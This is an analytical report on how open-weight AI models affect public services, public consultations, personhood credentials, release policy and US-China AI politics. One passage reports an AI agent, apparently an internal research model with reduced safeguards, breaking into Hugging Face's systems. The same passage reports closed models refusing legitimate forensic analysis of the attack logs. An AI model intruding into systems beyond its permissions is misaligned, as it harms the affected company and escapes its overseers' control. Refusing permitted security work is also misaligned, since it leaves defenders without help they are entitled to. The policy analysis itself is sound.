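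Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims. Some letters in these cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. In American federal courts, people without lawyers now bring a larger share of cases than before 2022, and their cases have become longer on average. In Brazil, some people used AI to forge medical certificates for disability benefits. But most people in the 84 cases seem to have acted in good faith.

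Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to show how much AI contributed. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The search also favoured cases that officials had noticed and discussed in public, which could make AI's effects look too large or too small. People can easily blame AI for long, fluent letters but may not notice its help with a short form.

In nearly all the cases, AI wrote the text and a person did everything else. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents navigating government websites on their own. Closed chatbots can write a legal letter for little or nothing, so most of these cases would probably have happened without open models. Openness may matter more once agents can file thousands of claims, because a company can limit how its customers use its model but can't limit people who run their own copy.

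The strain has been moderate. Samuel Hammond expected AI-assisted lawsuits to overwhelm American courts between 2032 and 2035, and so push many disputes into private arbitration. The increase in lawsuits began earlier than he forecast, but the courts are still working. Public bodies responded in 56% of the 84 cases, mostly with small measures.

| Response | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
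| Introducing AI tools | 25% | Brazil improved its detection of forged medical certificates |
| Adding obstacles | 17% | Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation |
| Redesigning the service | 15% | South Korea let people check whether case numbers were real |

Obstacles such as fees work quickly, but they can exclude the wrong people. Australia has considered bringing back fees for requests for government information. A $30 fee would hardly deter a company that wanted a competitor's documents, but it might stop someone on benefits from asking for her own file. Many countries also forbid fees for welfare applications, and fees don't make each letter shorter. The Dutch government used a narrower remedy when agents were filing large numbers of objections to property valuations. It stopped them from collecting fees on certain kinds of request, which removed their reason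 to file without charging homeowners.

A rise in requests can also mean that a service is reaching more of the people it was meant for. Governments often budget on the assumption that many people will never claim. Suppose a million people are entitled to $1,000 each and 60% claim it, at a cost of $600 million. If AI helps raise that share to 90%, the cost rises to $900 million, although every claim is valid. To keep to its budget, the government would have to cut each payment to about $667. Difficult forms had kept spending down by stopping eligible people from claiming. When AI helps people complete those forms, politicians have to decide openly whether to spend more or pay each person less.

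Public bodies can use AI to read AI-written text. In Britain, planning offices have used it to analyse opinions in large numbers of public comments. In most of these cases the tools handled only one step, and the law often requires a person to make the final decision. Schmitz and colleagues think better forms and digital identity checks would help more, but large reforms can take years. Governments may keep adding obstacles because nothing else is ready when the requests arrive.

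### Who is speaking in a public debate?

An official who reads 500 letters about a new road usually assumes that about 500 people care about it. AI lets one person invent hundreds of residents, each with a family, a writing style and a slightly different complaint. If 60 people write in support of the road and 40 against, an opponent who adds letters from 100 invented residents cuts apparent support from 60% to 30%. People may then change their minds or keep quiet because they think their neighbours disagree with them.

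Samuel Hammond predicted that by about 2030 AI lobbyists would flood congressional offices with emails and calls, even imitating local dialects. So far there is more evidence of ordinary people using AI to write on their own behalf. Only a few of the 84 cases involved organised hostile campaigns, such as mass challenges to voters' registrations. But statistics will not count invented people who are convincing enough to pass as real.

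Real people's views can also be ignored. Authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed some consultation responses in batches. This saves time, but a resident who used AI because she writes poorly may have her objection dismissed along with the invented ones. Officials who dislike the public's answer also have a new excuse to ignore it. Authorities can reduce the problem by judging arguments instead of counting letters, since a good point about drainage is still good if an invented person makes it. This doesn't work for petitions, which are meant to show how many people support a demand.

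Bullock and colleagues describe one way to make it harder to fake the support of many people. On the social network X, users can propose notes that correct misleading posts. A note appears only if enough people find it useful, and the software gives more weight to agreement between people with opposing politics. Somebody with a thousand similar accounts therefore gains little. AI makes it easier to run accounts that pretend to hold opposing politics, but the operator would have to maintain them long enough to build a convincing record. Anyone can inspect the software, which helps honest users trust it but also shows cheats what to imitate.

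Other AI personas might have their owners' permission. Researchers have proposed "digital twins" that learn a citizen's views and could vote for her on matters she has no time to study. Bullock and colleagues think this might be reasonable if the twin were right 99% of the time. But even a small error rate could change the result if the errors all favoured the same side, which could happen if most twins ran on the same model. If 50.4% of voters support a proposal and the twins wrongly move 1% of all votes from yes to no, it loses with 49.4%.

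### Proving that somebody is a person

A personhood credential would let people prove online that they are human without giving their names. Suppose a post office issues them. It checks that a woman is a real person who doesn't already have one, then digitally signs a secret number on her phone without seeing it. When she joins a website, her phone proves that it holds a signed number and creates a pseudonym that is always the same on that site but different on every other. The site learns that she is a person with no other account there, and the post office doesn't learn which sites she has joined. This is close to the permanent pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick proposed in 2001.

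Such a credential would not prove that a person wrote the words, because people could let AI post for them or rent out their credentials. But having to rent credentials would make fake accounts more expensive. In the US, passing a text-message check costs $0.26 per account, so 10,000 fake accounts cost $2,600. If people charged $20 to lend a credential, the same number would cost $200,000, and any of the lenders might tell a journalist about the scheme.

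Proof of personhood makes honest users less anonymous, even if the cryptography works perfectly. A dissident can abandon an ordinary account and start again under another name, but if her pseudonym is permanent, one careless remark could connect her to everything she has written on that site. Websites may also require other personal details. Suppose that in a city of 300,000 people, one in 50 lives in a user's neighbourhood, one in 20 shares her profession and one in 30 is her age. If these traits are unrelated, only about ten people match all three.

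The organisation that issues credentials would also become powerful. A government that could refuse or cancel credentials could shut its critics out of public life, and people without identity papers might never get a credential. Bullock and colleagues warn that identity checks could grow into constant surveillance, and want people to control what they reveal and to whom. Several independent issuers would make exclusion harder, but they would need a way to stop people from collecting a credential from each.

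These drawbacks are easier to justify in some places than in others. A petition site has to count people, so it has good reason to ask for a credential. Workers discussing a dangerous factory on a forum mainly need to speak freely, and a few fake workers may do less harm there than a credential requirement that frightens away real ones.

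## How much of the effect comes from openness itself?

Many of the problems described so far, from doubtful bug reports to invented residents, would exist even if no company had ever published a model. To see which effects depend on openness, we can imagine three ways the same models could spread. Companies could publish the weights, as many do now. They could keep the weights private but let everyone use the models cheaply. Or they could give access only to a few governments and large firms.

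### The same models in three worlds

| Effect on cooperation | Open release | Cheap closed access | Access for a few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods of reports, applications and claims | Yes | Yes, but companies can limit heavy users | Little |
| Polished work that colleagues have to repair | Yes | Yes | Only where people have access |
| Help with negotiating and running a group | Yes | Yes | Only for the few, who can use it against everyone else |
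| Pricing agents that avoid price wars | Yes | Yes | Yes, and customers have no agents |
| A mediator that no AI company can overhear | Yes | No | No |
| An arbitrator that stays the same for ten years | Yes | Only if its developer agrees | Only for the few, if its developer agrees |
| Gangs that use AI unobserved | Yes | Harder | Rare |
| Government critics whose AI nobody can cut off | Yes | No | No |

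These are judgements, because we have no 2026 without open weights to compare with. Those in the first four rows are the most certain. The main experiments on teamwork used closed models, and Stenberg blamed the early surge of reports at curl on people using ChatGPT.

The other four rows depend on properties of open weights that a cheap service can't easily copy. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, run it privately, use it without the developer monitoring them, and keep it permanently. Privacy lets a union tell a mediator what pay rise it would accept, but it also lets a gang hide its plans. Once an opposition party or a secret police force has downloaded a model, nobody can take it away.

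*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how an openly released model helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in in July 2026. An AI agent had got into some of the company's systems, and OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the closed models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no outside AI company saw the evidence. Public release isn't the only solution to this problem. Commey suggests that closed developers could offer verified investigators an emergency mode, or that organisations could keep a private model ready.

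Cheap access to closed models may depend on competition from open ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the cost of hacking tasks that two models always solved. At advertised prices, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. If open models disappeared, closed developers would have less reason to keep their prices down, although nobody knows how much they would charge.

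Access to closed models can also end suddenly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking abilities, and later removed them, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The legal affairs site Lawfare reports that these were the first such US controls on an AI model. The day after they were imposed, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could run it across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare regards both releases as responses to the controls. Models take months to build, so the controls can only have affected when these two were released and how they were advertised. But foreign customers had seen that a cheap, widely available model could be restricted to a few users overnight.

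### How far behind are open models?

AISI measures the lag between open and closed models by finding a closed model that performs about as well as an open one and counting the months between their releases. It used 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it was four months behind.

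In a longer test, models had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so it was nearly seven months behind. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

AISI regards the longer test as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lacked active defenders, so they were easier to attack than a well-protected company's. But the researchers did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so those models may be slightly more capable than they seemed.

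On a general capability index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. A newer measurement, published on 16 October in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate index of hacking ability. The two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap in hacking has grown since July.

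These estimates compare only released models. Companies also have unreleased models, such as the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, so the gap between open models and the most capable models in existence may be larger than estimated.

### What does a delay buy?

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. Whether that is enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose open models trail by six months. A browser company that needs two months to repair the flaws a new model can find will finish with four months to spare. A hospital that needs ten months to replace its old machines will be exposed for four months, and a parliament that needs two years to pass a law will pass it eighteen months after the open models arrive.

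Defenders also need access to the closed model during those months. If the developer gives access only to large companies, the maintainers of a small software project may not find out what the model can do until an open model catches up.

Delaying open release does not protect against harms that closed models already cause. For example, German courts received thousands of pages of AI-written claims, which did not require an open model. A delay helps only with harms that depend on modifying a model or avoiding its developer's supervision.

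### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model can delay defenders more than attackers. A state agency or organised gang might steal the weights, train its own model on a closed model's answers, or use a foreign release. A small software project is less likely to have these options. Commey turned this into a mathematical model.

Each group finds an adequate substitute at a rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it has one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Publishing the model gives it to everyone immediately. If q is how much ability the model gives a group, release therefore adds

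q × e^(−λt)

to the ability that the group would otherwise expect to have by then. With Commey's main assumptions, the results after one year are:

| Group | λ | Average wait | Chance of a substitute | q | Ability added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Release helps defenders slightly more than attackers, even though the model is more useful to attackers, because attackers were more likely to find a substitute anyway. At these rates, release would help attackers more after one year if the model were more than about 1.28 times as useful to them as to defenders. Commey's main assumptions already put that ratio at about 1.16. Opportunists get almost the full benefit of release because they would hardly ever find a substitute.

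Commey then compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time. A developer can offer the model only through a controlled service, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it immediately with safeguards, or publish it with few safeguards. Safeguards deter some opportunists, although skilled attackers can remove them.

Under the main assumptions, giving defenders early access scores −1.07, publishing with safeguards −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and publishing with few safeguards −1.96. Higher scores are better. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. These shares depend on which combinations he tried, so they are not probabilities. When he allowed a wider range of values, controlled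 access was best in 32% and publishing with safeguards in 33%.

Commey's weakest assumption concerns the benefits of openness. He assigns a benefit of 0.08 a year to controlled access and 0.34 to publishing with safeguards. These figures are meant to include privacy, competition, local control and the ability to inspect a model, the main ways openness could help people cooperate. But the numbers are illustrative, and Commey calls his ranking of the policies' benefits his most consequential structural assumption.

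Commey's model assumes that publishing with safeguards has larger benefits than controlled access, by 0.26 a year. At the model's discount rate of 0.35 a year, a permanent advantage of that size is worth about 0.74 (0.26 / 0.35), but publishing with safeguards beats controlled access by only 0.35 in total. By this rough calculation, controlled access would win by about 0.4 if the two policies had equal benefits. The model can therefore be used to identify which facts matter, but not to measure how much openness helps cooperation, because Commey had to assume the answer.

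### Does openness make developers race or collaborate?

Openness also affects how AI developers treat each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considering openness about code, research, data, safety methods, capabilities and goals separately. He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term, but was more worried about what would happen when developers came close to building very advanced AI.

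A developer with a long lead can use some of that time for safety work. Suppose a company is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to test a new system. It can finish the tests and still be first. But if publishing its code and research has cut its lead to two months, it will lose that lead during testing. Bostrom concluded that openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make careful developers less likely to win. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was more clearly good, since it would help rivals avoid accidents and know each other's intentions.

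He also suggested that sharing could make a race less intense, because developers who expect to benefit from advanced AI even if somebody else builds it have less reason to hurry and can more easily agree to be careful.

Bostrom's worry applies only partly to today's open weights. Someone who downloads a model gets a finished product, but not the chips or the full method needed to train a better one. The leading companies also keep their best models closed, and most open models come from the companies behind them. These releases put commercial pressure on the leaders without giving away the leaders' methods. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lends some support to Bostrom's more hopeful argument, suggesting that competitive open models could lower the stakes of the frontier race for many countries. But a country will feel safe without its own frontier model only if it expects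 others to keep publishing theirs.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, are much more favourable to openness. They argue that even far more advanced AI should be open, because openness would help researchers make it safe, would preserve a balance of power, and would help people develop decentralised ways to coordinate. In their view, only open AI can provide coordination mechanisms that people can trust.

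There is good reason to think openness itself matters, because it lets two rival countries check a shared AI mediator for bias. The mediator could favour one of them slightly in every deal, and neither country should have to take the developer's word that it doesn't. If the weights are public, both can test it on thousands of invented disputes.

People could also trust a closed mediator. They already trust banks and courts whose computers they can't inspect, because auditors can examine them and abuse is punishable by law. Independent auditors could test a closed mediator too. Publishing a mediator's weights doesn't prove which model is running, and a party with its own copy can search privately for arguments that sway it. Even where openness is necessary, only the mediator has to be open, so two countries can share one without anyone publishing the world's most capable model.

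### Governments that want both openness and control

China's government has supported open release while considering restrictions on it. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open-source AI, and also called for laws and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that the commerce ministry had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The most restrictive option was a ban on public release.

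Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests several reasons why the Chinese government had not cracked down on them. Chinese companies have too few chips to serve the whole world themselves, and open models win them attention, investment and goodwill. Like Samuel Hammond, Webster thinks China's control of its networks limits the danger from dissidents. And because American models are about six months ahead, American companies will probably run into new dangers first, which would give China time to stop its own releases.

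On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover running restricted models abroad but not using them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Within a week, a state-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The government therefore let open release continue but favoured online services, which it can later order a company to cut off.

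In the United States, the dispute became public in July, after reports that officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and more than twenty other companies signed an open letter opposing the ban, and OpenAI joined them days later, according to CEPA, another think tank. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), describes how open-source software came to support most of the internet.

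Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban in a company statement. He argued that attackers are unlikely to be law-abiding American businesses, so a ban would not stop them. By the same reasoning, a ban would take private mediators away from unions and firms but leave gangs with the same tools. But Amodei rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He was most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a weapon quickly, while defence would take years. He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and stricter controls on chips.

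Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells closed models and NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open ones. Still, neither wants a ban, so they disagree less than it appears. Testing would replace a general argument about openness with evidence about each model.

Testing would work only if China took part, because American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can work only at the right points, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. AsiaOne reports that in September the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI.

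### Relying on another country's weights

Chinese models rose from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, according to CNAS (2026). Users who have downloaded a model can keep it whatever China decides. But Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, points out that they control only that version and still depend on Chinese companies for improvements. For example, a city could keep running its old fraud detector while fraudsters used newer models to get past it.

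*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, reports that Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland built national models on open weights from the French company Mistral. These projects can adapt a model to their own languages without paying for all of its training, but they would need a new supplier if Mistral stopped publishing weights.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published after China announced its draft controls, describes them as a potential shift away from the country's long support for open weights. Foreign users still depend less on the supplier of an open model than on the supplier of a closed one. If China stopped open releases, they would miss out on future models but could keep using the ones they already had, whereas foreign customers could lose products they were already using when the United States restricted Anthropic's.

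Smaller countries could reduce the risk by working together. Stanford FSI describes a possible "third stack", an alternative to American and Chinese technology that uses open models and varied hardware. It would require a group of countries to agree on common standards and pool their purchasing power. The Tony Blair Institute warns that countries often waste resources when they build their own open models from scratch.

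Countries could save money by sharing the cost of a model, but this creates a collective action problem. Suppose ten countries would each gain $300 million from a model that costs $1 billion to build. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $100 million and come out $200 million ahead. But if they publish the weights, a country that refuses to pay can download the model anyway. They could restrict the model to countries that pay, but then it would no longer be open.

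### Choices between full release and secrecy

In a staged release, a developer first gives limited access to a model and publishes the weights later. According to Commey, OpenAI announced its early model GPT-2 and published the largest version 264 days later, while Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) supports releasing models in tiers as an alternative to complete openness or secrecy.

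Staged release gives groups time to prepare for what they can foresee. An online community could test whether the new model gets past its checks on newcomers, and change those checks before anyone can run the model privately. Eleven days is too short for most volunteer groups to do this. Once the weights are out, the effects are the same as with immediate release, so staging helps little if nobody uses the delay.

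Giving defenders the model first has a clearer purpose, because they can repair shared software before attackers have the same tool. Suppose defenders finish their repairs at a rate μ, and determined attackers find a substitute at a rate λ. The chance that the defenders finish before both the attackers' success and public release after τ years is

[μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)].

With Commey's main values for the speed of defenders (μ = 2.5) and attackers (λ = 0.95), a head start of three months succeeds 42% of the time, six months 60% and a year 70%. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. With slower defenders and faster attackers (μ = 0.5 and λ = 4), a year's head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Helping defenders work faster can therefore do more than extending the delay.

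Someone also has to choose which defenders get early access. If 100 organisations each receive a copy of the model, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. A shorter list would be safer but would leave out more of the small projects that are widely relied on. The developer could avoid leaks by letting defenders use the model only through its service, although Hugging Face's experience suggests that the service must allow legitimate security work. Early access can also damage trust between countries, because a government outside the group may suspect that those inside are looking for ways to attack it.

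A publicly owned model could serve everyone without depending on a company's profits. A public body could promise to keep one version running for the length of a contract and let outside experts inspect it. But a teachers' union negotiating with the state would be unlikely to tell a state-run mediator what it would settle for. Public ownership also gives a government another source of power over its citizens, unless an independent body runs the service.

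A public body could instead fund a small open model for mediation and arbitration. A small model trained for mediation can do this work well, so groups would gain privacy and a stable version without anyone releasing a frontier model. This would not help a group whose opponent uses a much stronger agent to bargain, and a small model might miss forged evidence that a stronger one would catch.
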